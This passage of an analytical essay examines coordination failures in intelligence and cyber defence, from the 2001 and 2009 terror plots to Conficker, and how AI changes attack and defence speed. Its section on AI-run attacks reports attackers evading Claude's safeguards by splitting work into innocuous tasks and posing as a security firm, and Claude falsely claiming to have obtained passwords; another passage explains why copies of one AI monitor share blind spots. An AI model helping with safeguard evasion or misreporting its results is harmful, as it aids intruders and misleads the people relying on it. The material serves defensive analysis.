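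The reforms did more to combine the agencies' information than to coordinate their actions. The director gained influence over budgets but not command of the agencies, most of which still belonged to other departments. The centre could plan joint operations and assign roles, but the law barred it from directing how agencies carried out those operations. Posner worried that centralisation would reduce the variety of views, so that one mistaken assumption could spread across the agencies.

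The system's best-known test came on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner carrying nearly 300 people from Amsterdam to Detroit, using explosives hidden in his underwear. The device failed to detonate properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

Five weeks earlier Abdulmutallab's father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria to warn that his son had fallen in with extremists and might be in Yemen. The embassy passed on the warning, and the new centre entered the son's name in its database. Intelligence agencies also knew that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen wanted to attack the United States and, according to press reports, had picked up talk of a Nigerian. Nobody linked these reports or put Abdulmutallab on the no-fly list. When State Department staff checked whether he had a visa, they misspelled his name and missed his valid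 visa.

This time the agencies had largely shared their information. A White House review in January 2010 found that the analysts who needed the reports had access to them but failed to connect them. Analysts at both the CIA and the centre had the job of combining terrorism reports, a deliberate overlap so that one could catch what the other missed, but neither made the connection. The review also found no working process for tracking threats and holding an agency accountable for following up each lead. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported later that year that the centre had not seen itself as the one body responsible for piecing threats together. By then the centre had set up teams whose main job was to pursue leads.

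So the reforms had removed much of the secrecy and some of the legal confusion, but an important part of the failure remained eight years later.

### Would bounded AI tasks have joined the pieces?

Much of the missing work sounds like something an AI system could now do in seconds. The table lists each missed step and what a bounded task could have contributed with today's tools.

| Missed step | Bounded task | What people would still have had to do |
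|---|---|---|
| The NSA reports only the name "Nawaf" (late 1999) | Search the agency's own records for his full name | Ask for the search |
| No watchlisting (January and March 2000) | Flag any cable linking a suspect to a US visa or flight, and draft the entry | Approve the entry |
| Message to the FBI stays on hold (January 2000) | List unsent messages every day | Release the message or refuse it |
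| Nobody speaks up in New York (June 2001) | Compare the photographs with CIA and FBI files | Let the tool read both agencies' files |
| Nobody researches the Phoenix memo's theory (July and August 2001) | Alert everyone named on it and find similar reports | Judge the theory and decide what to do |
| Moussaoui's links remain unknown (August 2001) | Compare his case with other FBI files | Question Ressam and press the British |
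| Search for the two men finds nothing (September 2001) | Search databases under many spellings | Treat the search as urgent |
| Misspelled name hides a visa (2009) | Match names that are nearly the same | Cancel the visa |

The NSA's failure is the simplest in the table. The agency's database already contained information identifying "Nawaf" as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but nobody had asked the agency to search for it. An automatic search on every new name would have found his surname two months before the CIA learned it in Bangkok.

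Watchlisting is the strongest case for bounded tasks. The relevant cables were all inside the CIA, the rule for watchlisting was clear, and a system could have applied it to each cable as it arrived. Adding Mihdhar to the watchlist between 5 and 15 January 2000 might have stopped him at Los Angeles airport. A later entry could have caught him when he applied for his new visa in June 2001, but would have been less useful against Hazmi, who stayed in the country after he first arrived. The Commission thought that detaining the two men could have derailed the plan, though al-Qaeda might have found replacements.

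Matching aliases was another bounded task that a program could have performed. In the spring of 2001, CIA analysts were studying reports about "Mukhtar", an al-Qaeda associate who seemed to be planning attacks. In June a source said that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was recruiting people to go to the United States. On 28 August the Bin Laden unit received a cable identifying Mukhtar as Mohammed's nickname, but nobody connected it with the earlier reports. A program that checked each new alias against old files would almost certainly have found the match. But the match would have come two weeks before the attacks, without any hijackers' names, and somebody would still have had to recognise its importance.

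The Phoenix and Moussaoui files show that finding a correct link may not be enough to prompt action. Williams's Phoenix memo described an aviation student in Arizona who had pictures of both bin Laden and Khattab on his wall. Six weeks later, French officials linked Moussaoui, another aviation student, to the same Khattab. Both reports were at FBI headquarters, and a modern language model asked to compare them would probably have found the link. However, the analyst who held the memo believed that Khattab had never taken orders from bin Laden, and the lawyers had already rejected the Khattab connection as grounds for a warrant. The link might have made them reconsider, or they might have dismissed it for the same reasons as before.

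False alarms would limit these tools as well. Suppose a linking system reads 10,000 reports a month and wrongly flags 2 percent of them. Checking the 200 false leads, at half an hour each, would take an analyst 100 hours. One person with time set aside could manage this, but the FBI's Bin Laden analysts, who were already working nights and weekends, could not have added it to their other duties.

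A tool also has to be set to look for the right thing. In *Foresight — and Hindsight*, another chapter of its report, the 9/11 Commission criticised the CIA's Counterterrorist Center for never analysing how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon. Such an analysis would soon have shown that they needed a suicide operative able to fly a large jet. The centre could then have told other agencies to watch for suspects taking flying lessons, and the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have matched what they were watching for. In 2001 it was nobody's job to ask how an enemy might attack and what preparations would be visible. An AI system could do that analysis today if someone asked it those questions.

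For most of these steps, the remedy is a bounded task and a named person who has to respond to its results. A daily list of unsent messages would have changed little if the deputy chief could ignore it as easily as the email. It might have worked if each message on hold for more than two days had gone to his superior, with the deputy chief's name beside it.

An AI agent running continuously might have kept asking about the unsent message until somebody answered. In March 2000 it could have done the rereading that an analyst later did in her free time. But it would have needed permission to read CIA, NSA and FBI files, and the restrictions that kept people in the New York meeting from speaking would have applied to it too. If the agencies had been willing to give a machine that access and the duty to pursue the case, they could have given both to a person.

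## What does it cost many institutions to act together against one adversary?

The CIA and the FBI at least answered to the same president, who could have ordered them to share a case. Nobody has that authority over the software firm, the hospital and the power company, or over the foreign companies and police forces that a real attack would soon involve. They would have to form a defensive coalition, and the work of coordinating it can grow much faster than its membership.

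### Links, queues and consents

If every member of a coalition has to stay in touch with every other, *n* members need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Five members need 10 links, and 20 members need 190. Each link requires a reachable contact and an agreement about what the two sides may share. Few coalitions need every possible link, so the formula gives an upper limit.

The usual remedy is to put one body in charge. If one of the 20 leads, the other 19 need only a link to the leader, but every request then goes through one office and may have to queue. Suppose requests arrive at random and the office deals with them one at a time, handling six an hour on average, with some taking much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time between sending a request and having it dealt with is 1/(6 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the average number arriving per hour. This is one hour when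 *a* is 5 and ten hours when *a* is 5.9.

So 18 percent more work makes the wait ten times as long. An attack is likely to cause such a surge, because all the members call at once. If two offices can each decide half of the 5.9 requests without consulting the other, the mean time falls to about 20 minutes. But one office might then tell the hospital to disconnect while the other tells the power company to wait.

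The need for consent can also delay a plan or make it fail. If a plan needs ten organisations to agree, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of agreeing in time, all ten will do so only 60 percent of the time. A plan that can go ahead with any eight of the ten would have enough agreement 99 percent of the time. Coalitions gain a lot from plans that still work when one or two members refuse, but some kinds of defence fail if even one member is missing.

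### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the difference in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In one of his examples, each person on a low-lying island builds the stretch of sea wall beside their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the weakest contribution determines how safe everyone is. In another, several missile batteries around a city fire at a single incoming missile. One hit is enough to stop it, so the city's safety depends only on the best shot.

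Adding members to a coalition lowers the chance of success when every member must succeed, and raises it when one success is enough. Cyber defence involves both kinds of work. If 20 organisations each have a 98 percent chance of closing the attacker's way into their own systems, the chance that all 20 do so is only 67 percent. But if 20 laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of working out how the attacker's program operates, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent.

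Weak links matter more because members often lack good reason to fix their own. *Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, shows why. It begins with airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but may also load bags that another airline has screened badly.

The same problem could arise between the hospital and the power company. Suppose that each faces a 40 percent chance of a direct break-in over the next ten years, and that a break-in costs £1 million. For £300,000, either can buy security that stops all direct break-ins. This security does nothing against an attacker who arrives through the other organisation's trusted connection, which has a 30 percent chance of happening if the other is unprotected. The model assumes that the two routes are independent and that each organisation can suffer the loss only once. The hospital's expected costs are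 then:

| | Power company buys security | Power company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital buys security | £300,000 | £600,000 |
| Hospital doesn't | £400,000 | £580,000 |

The hospital should buy security if the power company does, but not otherwise. The power company faces the same choice. Without either being careless, both can therefore end up unprotected at an expected cost of £580,000 each, although both could have been safer for £300,000. A coordination body could fix this by getting one of them to commit firmly to buying security, because the other would then want to follow.

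In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply related mathematics to large groups of AI agents built on the same foundation model. They prove that when harm can spread between organisations and each decides for itself, they will spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the harm can spread. They also prove that a shared model sets a minimum for the average loss in the worst cases, which adding more agents doesn't lower because one fault can affect them all.

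The share of attacks that monitors miss has a similar floor. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10 percent of attacks. Three monitors whose mistakes were independent would all miss only 0.1 percent of attacks. But if the underlying model cannot recognise 8 percent of attacks, every copy of the monitor will miss them. A coalition whose 20 members all bought the same monitor would therefore still miss at least 8 percent of attacks, however many copies it ran.

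Buying AI models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

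Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. This follows partly from their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The assumption fits an attacker who can wreck a transformer with one command, but not a system in which a supervisor has to confirm the command first. Their numbers are only illustrative, so the results are qualitative. Still, the results give the power company a good reason to remove a dangerous remote command altogether, because a monitor has to keep improving as attackers become more capable, while a command that has been removed stays unavailable to them.

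### Blocking Conficker's domain names

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began spreading through Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released a month earlier. It joined the infected machines into a botnet, a network that its unknown author could command remotely. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how a group of companies, researchers and internet bodies tried to cut the author off from the botnet, which most estimates put at more than five million machines.

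Each infected machine generated a daily list of 250 random-looking domain names (addresses such as example.com) and tried to contact them. The program's author could produce the same list and needed to register only one name to send out new instructions. But researchers soon worked out how the program made its lists, so they could calculate each day's names in advance and register them first.

A similar effort against an earlier botnet, led by the company FireEye, had collapsed after about two weeks for lack of money. The first attempt against Conficker looked just as fragile. By late January 2009, the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day, largely at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Piscitello worked for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system.

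The effort became sustainable when ICANN waived its fees and the registries, which manage domain endings such as .com, agreed to block the names themselves. At first this took few agreements, because three companies ran the five endings that the original worm used. The group had worried about whether China's registry would cooperate, but it agreed quickly. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every name for the next ten days.

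The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The author could make this change alone, but the defenders had less than three weeks to find and persuade the registries of over 100 countries.

ICANN had never tried to contact all of these registries in an emergency, and some of the contact details it held were wrong. Some registries wanted a court order before they would block anything, which is a serious obstacle when the list of names to block changes every day. One accused ICANN of threatening it. Even so, the great majority cooperated, and the Rendon Group reports that the working group blocked all the names on 1 April.

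The group had already made mistakes on the shorter lists. In March it missed two or three names (the review gives both figures), and machines that contacted them upgraded to the new version. At 250 names a day, March required 7,750 registrations, so with two misses the group would have got more than 99.9 percent right. The same error rate on 50,000 names would leave about 13 gaps a day. But the longer list also made each gap less useful to the author. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one gap would reach about 1 percent of the machines, and 13 gaps about 12 percent.

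The group's size also became a problem. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, or 44,850 possible pairs. Members could no longer make major decisions on the list, and some worried that the worm's author was reading it. In mid-March the group had begun splitting into subgroups, led by a core of about a dozen people, or 66 pairs. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed approved of the split, but some leaders lost track of the effort as a whole.

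Most members were volunteers, and many had full-time jobs. That made it hard to find time to check the lists twice, or to hold anyone responsible for a missed name. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one said. Several thought two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the errors, at a small expense compared with the hours the volunteers gave.

Some of the work was less fragile. On 4 February the research institute SRI International published an analysis of the worm's code, which the group used although nobody from SRI had joined it yet. One good team could analyse the code for everyone, which made this a best-shot problem. Blocking the names was a weakest-link problem, since each new registry was another place where it could fail.

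Almost everyone interviewed thought the group had kept the author from using the botnet for a major attack, but they were judging their own work, and nobody knows what the author intended. The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, without using domain names, and in April the author used this route to install fake antivirus software. The group had contained the botnet but not removed it. A year after the worm appeared, at least five million machines were still infected with the older versions.

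The Conficker Working Group also had less time for other threats. One member told the Rendon Group, "One reason Zeus got so big was we were all working on Conficker." Zeus was separate and very profitable criminal software. A unified AI adversary could exploit this by starting several campaigns that the same few experts would have to counter.

### A faster task force in Iraq

The US special operations task force in Iraq shows how much coordination overhead an organisation can remove when it has a strong commander and a lot of money. General Stanley McChrystal took charge in October 2003. His units were excellent at individual raids, but al-Qaeda in Iraq, a loose network with many mid-level leaders, replaced its losses faster than the task force could inflict them. *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz, 2018) reports that the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

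At first, hardly anyone used the information from the raids. Captured computers and phones piled up in storage rooms, and teams waited days for another target. The Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency* describes how McChrystal put intelligence agencies under one roof with the task force, sent liaison officers to other organisations and had specialists in Washington examine captured material within hours. What a team found at one house could then lead it to another on the same night.

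McChrystal also let subordinates decide on raids without asking him first, which spread the queue of decisions across many people instead of one. To keep their decisions coordinated, he held a daily briefing where everyone heard the same information and the current priorities.

Mooney (2014) reports that this daily briefing lasted 90 minutes and grew from about 50 people to more than 7,000. If 7,000 people attended all of it, it took 10,500 working hours a day, as much as 1,050 people working ten-hour shifts. But 7,000 people form about 24 million possible pairs, and one broadcast can give them a common picture that they could not get by phoning each other. In effect, McChrystal used a large, fixed amount of staff time every day so that thousands of separate decisions would take less work.

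The increase in raids came from more equipment and staff as well as better coordination. The task force went from one Predator drone and a helicopter with a camera to dozens of surveillance aircraft and other sensors, and from roughly a dozen interrogation staff to more than 100. We can't tell from the total how many of the extra raids came from sharing and delegation alone.

The number of raids is also a poor measure of whether they worked. In September 2006, just after the task force reached 300 raids a month, Iraq had more than 1,400 violent incidents a week. The figure rose to nearly 1,800 the following summer before falling below 200 by the end of 2009. Shultz attributes the fall partly to the task force, but also to 30,000 extra troops, a new strategy for protecting the population, and an alliance with Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda. The task force's commanders say they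 could see the network weakening well before the violence fell, which is plausible, but they were judging their own work.

Lamb and Munsing (2011), in *Secret Weapon*, are more positive about the teams' importance and more worried about how fragile they were. Team leaders had limited authority over people from other agencies, and senior officers spent much of their time persuading those agencies not to withdraw their support. The task force tried to earn trust by giving away its own information first, and told its staff to "share until it hurts".

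The teams shared information internally, but at first they did not share it with the ordinary army units around them. In the city of Tal Afar, special forces sometimes raided houses without telling the regiment responsible for the area, even when its soldiers were based within walking distance. Cooperation could lapse whenever a new task force leader arrived. Some raids also harmed bystanders and turned local people against the Americans. Computer defenders who delegate decisions should expect milder versions of these problems, such as a fast team cutting off a supplier that another team was quietly watching.

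The arrangement began to decay in 2008 because it had succeeded. As violence fell, agencies returned to their usual priorities and sent fewer and less experienced people. Lamb and Munsing call the mood "fusion fatigue". Members of the Conficker group also burned out, and by the end of 2009 some national registries had said they would stop blocking domain names. Both coalitions could manage a heavy overhead in an emergency but struggled to sustain it for years.

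Comparing a cyber coalition to the task force also understates how hard the coalition would be to coordinate. McChrystal commanded the task force's core, and his most important partners belonged to the same government. The people fighting Conficker had to ask competing companies and foreign registries for favours. A hospital and a power company working together would probably be closer to the Conficker group's position than to McChrystal's.

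### Does an AI adversary escape these costs?

The case for a unified AI adversary depends on it having almost no coordination overhead. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, where they write that AI agents can speed up an attacker's coordination. But they also warn that failures can cascade through multi-agent systems. Tests of AI agents working together suggest that these failures matter as much as the faster coordination.

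*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of AI agents working in teams and sorted the failures into 14 types. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, such as when one withheld information another needed or ignored what it had been told. Others came from badly designed roles or poor checking of finished work. Most of these types of failure are also familiar in human organisations.

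*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss more directly. Two coding agents each had to add a feature to the same program and could message each other. On average, their success rate was 30 percent lower than when one agent did both jobs. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners would do. The agents were cooperative and their tasks were compatible, so conflicting aims can't explain the loss.

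Whether teamwork helps depends heavily on the kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On a financial analysis task that divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 80 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Agents that worked separately and without checks amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold under a coordinator.

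An attack includes some work that can be done in parallel and some that must be done in order. Copies of an AI can scan thousands of companies for the same flaw with little communication. Moving from the hospital through the contractor to the power company happens in steps, and a mistake at one step can spoil the next, so one copy might do it better than ten. An adversary can appoint a coordinator to reduce errors, but it then has its own queue of work waiting for the coordinator, which also becomes a more valuable target for defenders.

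These experiments used models from 2025. The best models today are much more capable and may lose less to poor coordination. The agents that got into Hugging Face's networks in 2026 also show that an intrusion can succeed despite imperfect teamwork. Defenders would be unwise to rely on poor coordination to stop an AI attacker, but they would be equally wrong to treat a thousand copies as a thousand times as effective as one.

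What copies with a single aim do save becomes clearer when their position is set beside the difficulties of the Conficker group:

| Source of overhead | Conficker Working Group | Copies of one AI with one aim |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the goal | Members disagreed about whether to clean infected machines or only contain them | Largely avoided |
| Permission | Fee waivers, national laws, court orders | Avoided |
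| Rivalry | Disputes over publicity, credit and data | Largely avoided |
| Trust | Members vetted newcomers and feared a spy on the list | Reduced, but a copy must check that a message isn't from a defender |
| Sharing what one member learns | Uneven, through lists and private contacts | Fast if a channel exists, though the receiver can misread it |
| Dividing the work | Subgroups that lost touch with each other | Still costly |
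| Catching mistakes | Too few people to check the lists | Still costly, because another copy may make the same mistake |
| Fatigue | Burnout within months | Avoided, though somebody's computers must keep running |

Skipping consents mostly saves time. In a hypothetical response, ten consents and ten handoffs of work must happen one after another. Each consent takes four hours, each handoff takes 15 minutes, and each of the 20 steps has an independent 95 percent chance of going right. The coalition needs 42.5 hours and succeeds 36 percent of the time. Copies that skip the consents but still make the handoffs need 2.5 hours, so they are 17 times as fast, but they succeed only 60 percent of the time.

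As with pre-authorised action, defenders can save some of that time by getting consent before an attack. After Conficker, ICANN created a procedure that lets registries quickly get a waiver from their contracts in an emergency. The software firm, the hospital and the power company could likewise agree now which records they will share and who may order a joint clean-up.

The copies' shared blind spots also help the defenders, because only one of the 20 laboratories has to find a trick that exposes or confuses the copies. Using that trick everywhere is again a weakest-link problem, because the hospital still has to install whatever the laboratory sends.

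## Can human decisions keep pace with an attack run by AI?

Before the hospital can install the laboratory's fix, somebody has to notice the attack, understand it and decide what to do. An attacker goes through the same four stages when it spots a weakness, works out how to exploit it, chooses its next move and makes it. AI can speed up every stage, but it speeds up the decisions that people have to make the least, and defenders have many more of those.

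### How long each interval takes

Most published figures come from companies that sell security products and measure the cases they happen to see.

Attackers find openings much faster than defenders notice intruders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in July 2026 that AI had cut some of the attackers' work, such as searching for flaws, from weeks to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. In the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2024, attackers had been inside for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. More than half of the victims first heard about the intrusion from an outsider, sometimes through a ransom note.

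To use a weakness, an attacker needs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Hughes (2026), in *Cybersecurity’s Economics Are Broken. Automation Alone Won’t Fix It*, estimates that a working exploit takes about $2,000 and a few hours to produce. Hughes runs IBM's security services and was writing an opinion piece, so this is an informed judgement rather than a survey result. Defenders can take months to understand an attack. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, mentions that OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with malicious packages in May 2026. Nobody worked out who was behind it until September.

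Decision time is the hardest interval to estimate. An attacker may have nobody to consult, while a defender's decision can take two minutes or two days, depending on who has the authority to make it and whether that person can be reached.

The usual measure of how quickly intruders carry out an attack is "breakout time", the time they take to get from the first machine to another. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. Defenders' repairs are far slower. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws it studied in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network within the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

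The gap between minutes and weeks is too wide for differences in method to explain, although these figures aren't directly comparable. CrowdStrike and Mandiant studied different victims, and a company can lock out an intruder within minutes without having patched anything.

### What faster analysis gains

Suppose the power company needs ten hours to respond to an intrusion. Analysts spend four hours studying records, and approvals and phone calls take the other six. If an AI system does the analysis 100 times faster, that step takes 2.4 minutes. The whole response still takes 6.04 hours, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast as before.

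A better AI system would hardly help. Even with instant analysis, the approvals and calls would still take six hours, the same kind of limit that held back the hospital's log review. The company could match the gain from AI by instead cutting those steps to two hours.

Pre-authorised action changes the result much more. Suppose managers could have given five hours' worth of the approvals in advance, and the remaining hour is for calls that have to happen during the attack:

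| | Approvals during the attack | Approvals in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by people | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Analysis by AI | 6.04 hours | 1.04 hours |

Fast analysis alone makes the response 1.7 times as fast, and advance approval alone makes it twice as fast. Together they make it nearly ten times as fast, because with only one change, the other step still delays the response. A company that buys AI analysis but keeps its old approval process therefore gets only the 1.7-fold speedup.

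Even 1.04 hours is too slow against an intruder who breaks out in 29 minutes. The power company's rule for suspending a contractor's account is most useful here because it can take effect within seconds, before anyone has understood the attack. The suspension lasts four hours, and in that time the shift supervisor only has to decide whether to extend it, not settle the whole response. People can't complete six hours of approvals before the intruder breaks out, but they can usually make this one decision before the suspension ends, provided that the attacker has no other way in.

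The average response time will make the arrangement look better than it is. If advance approvals cover 80 percent of incidents, the average response takes about two hours. An attacker that learns the rules will aim for the other 20 percent, where the response still takes six hours.

The NCSC issued interim guidance on AI agents in August 2026. Under this guidance, organisations should choose how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose any technical controls (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). The options run from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act alone, and greater freedom calls for stronger controls. The guidance also warns against relying on the safety features built into the model. The suspension rule fits this advice, because the account's permissions limit the system's power and would still do so if the model misbehaved.

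### How far attacks already run without people

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at times making several requests a second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, or to decide what data to take.

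The attackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by splitting the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless, and by claiming to work for a security firm. People therefore kept control of the goal while the AI did tasks that others had defined, much as the proposal would have defenders do. The campaign suggests that human decisions need not slow an operation much if they are few and the people making them answer to nobody else.

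Claude mistakenly claimed to have obtained working passwords and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders can't easily test the 80 to 90 percent figure.

Later evidence supports this. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. In July, *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that researchers had found AI identifying flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions.

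*AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), an assessment by Congress's investigative agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an emerging trend of agents that run several stages of an attack with minimal human input. The examples it highlights are more modest. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, but got into devices with stolen passwords. The passwords were weak, and the devices' owners required no second proof of identity. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory in which AI agents looked up new techniques, tried them against security products and reported what went undetected. The laboratory worked on malware that people could use later, so it is better evidence of how fast attackers can prepare than of attacks that AI runs itself.

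Whether anyone has yet carried out a whole attack with no human help depends partly on how an attack is defined. In July 2026 the NCSC said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack "across the complete intrusion lifecycle" on real systems, according to SecurityWeek. Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed* describes a ransomware attack, named Jade Puffer by the security firm Sysdig, in which a person started the attack and an AI agent then did all the technical work, from scouting to encrypting and deleting a database. Both statements can be true if starting the attack counts as part of it. Salesforce also says such intrusions happen in milliseconds. Single steps may take milliseconds, but the fastest breakout in CrowdStrike's figures took 27 seconds.

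Whether a person started the attack makes little difference to defenders. If the later steps need no approval, the power company faces the same 29 minutes either way.

The agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expect the pace to increase. In June 2026 they warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). They also said that AI was making attacks faster and more complex and letting more people carry them out, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

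This was mainly a forecast, but it affects advance approvals. If the assumptions behind the power company's rule can go out of date within its six months, managers will have to review the rule more often, and some of the human time it saved during attacks will go into meetings between attacks.

### Why defenders can't simply copy attackers

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, describes the difficulty defenders face. He begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political.

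An attacker who tries an exploit soon learns whether it works. This suits an AI system, which can try something, see the result and try again. Defenders seldom get such clear feedback. If the hospital changes a firewall rule and nothing bad happens, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

Mistakes are also usually worse for defenders. An attacker whose attempt fails usually loses a little time. Defenders act on the live systems they are protecting, so a bad patch can cut off the connection that staff use to work from home. Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's point that to some board members, a botched defence that stops the company's computers would look much like an attack, except that they would have someone to blame. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action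 and answer for it.

Mistakes do more harm to a defender than to an attacker, and this matters even when the AI is very accurate. An attacker can tolerate a tool that usually fails, but if a hospital's defensive tool acts on 1,000 alerts a day and is wrong about 1 percent of them, it will disrupt something ten times a day, and the hospital will soon switch it off.

Many of the delays come from administration rather than analysis. Heaton's summary of the post lists getting money to replace an old server, finding a time when the hospital's computer staff can install a patch, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. An AI system could predict the effects of the firewall change, but the hospital's managers would still have to accept the blame if the prediction was wrong.

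Chismon slightly overstates the contrast. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has no clear sign of having gone unnoticed, and the spies who used Claude couldn't rely on its reports of success. Some defensive work also has a clear test, such as whether a disabled account can still log in. His point about responsibility is stronger, because no test can determine who should be responsible for a cancelled operation.

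He doesn't conclude that defenders should do without AI. *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes his advice to solve the problem "by explicitly considering the constraints" instead of imitating attackers and risking breakages. It is safest to start with AI that advises a person, works on a limited set of systems and does nothing that is hard to undo.

### Five factors for judging automation

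The NCSC post offers five factors for judging how risky it is to automate an action. In their ordinary sense, *reach* is how many systems the action touches, and *impact* is how much harm a mistake would do. *Criticality* is how important the affected systems are, *predictability* is how reliably people can say beforehand what the action will do, and *reversibility* is how easily they can undo it. Four actions from the running example would compare roughly like this:

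| Action | Reach | Impact of a mistake | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise threat reports for an analyst | One reader | An analyst misses something | Low | Moderate | Easy: read the originals |
| Suspend a contractor's account for four hours | One account | Late maintenance | Moderate | High | Easy: restore the account |
| Install an urgent patch across the hospital | Thousands of machines | Some equipment stops working | High | Low for old equipment | Slow, and sometimes impossible |
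| Disconnect the hospital from outside networks | Every outside connection | Delayed operations | Very high | Fairly high | Easy for the network, but not for patients |

The factors are more useful considered separately than added into one score. Disconnection is fairly predictable and takes one command to reverse, but patients can't get back the hours they lost. On old equipment, the patch is the least predictable action in the table, although it may look like routine maintenance.

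The company can also change an action to make it easier to reverse or to reduce its reach. For example, it can limit a suspension to four hours, or install a patch on 20 machines before the thousands of others. Installing the patch in stages takes longer, and an attacker can use the extra time.

All five factors describe the danger of acting, but defenders also have to weigh the danger of waiting. In the earlier calculation, disconnecting the hospital made sense once an attack was at least one-third likely. The factors would help managers estimate one part of that calculation, the harm a false alarm would do, but not how much damage an attacker could do while the managers deliberated.

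GAO's assessment leaves similar choices to lawmakers and agencies, offering 16 policy options without recommending any one of them. They include requiring human authorisation for important actions that an AI system starts, keeping a simpler, rule-based system or manual procedure ready in case the AI fails, and restricting autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in important roles until someone has certified it. A legislature that required human authorisation would need to say whether approval in advance counts. If it doesn't, the power company's time would go back up from about one hour to about six.

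Defenders are applying AI to some of the four intervals sooner than others. The NCSC is planning Cyber Shield, a national defence built on AI agents. According to CPO Magazine, it is likely to begin with finding flaws and detecting threats, while automatic containment of breaches is a much longer-term goal. So for some time defenders may notice and understand attacks much faster without deciding much faster, as in the example where ten hours became six.

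### Finding flaws is quicker than fixing them

In a British government pilot, AI sped up only part of the work. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs jointly with the science and technology department, held weekly sessions in which teams used AI to search the government's public code for flaws. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the official case study, reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month. The AI cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff costs.

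Some of the flaws were serious. One let an outsider run commands on a government computer by hiding them in a comment on a proposed code change. The attacker might then have stolen the passwords the computer used and taken over more of the project. The AI systems could also follow a weakness from one service into another, which traditional scanners can't do, according to the case study.

One team passed each body of code through six AI stages, each of which tested the previous stage's conclusions. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup protection. A staff member still checked every line before passing anything on, because agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them. According to the case study, poorly planned searches waste money on unimportant targets and leave overstretched security teams to sort out the results.

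Suppose a person needs an hour to check each of the 407 findings, and half of them matter and take eight hours each to fix. The work would take about 2,000 hours, more than a year for one person. At £50 an hour, it would cost £100,000, nearly eight times the bill for the AI.

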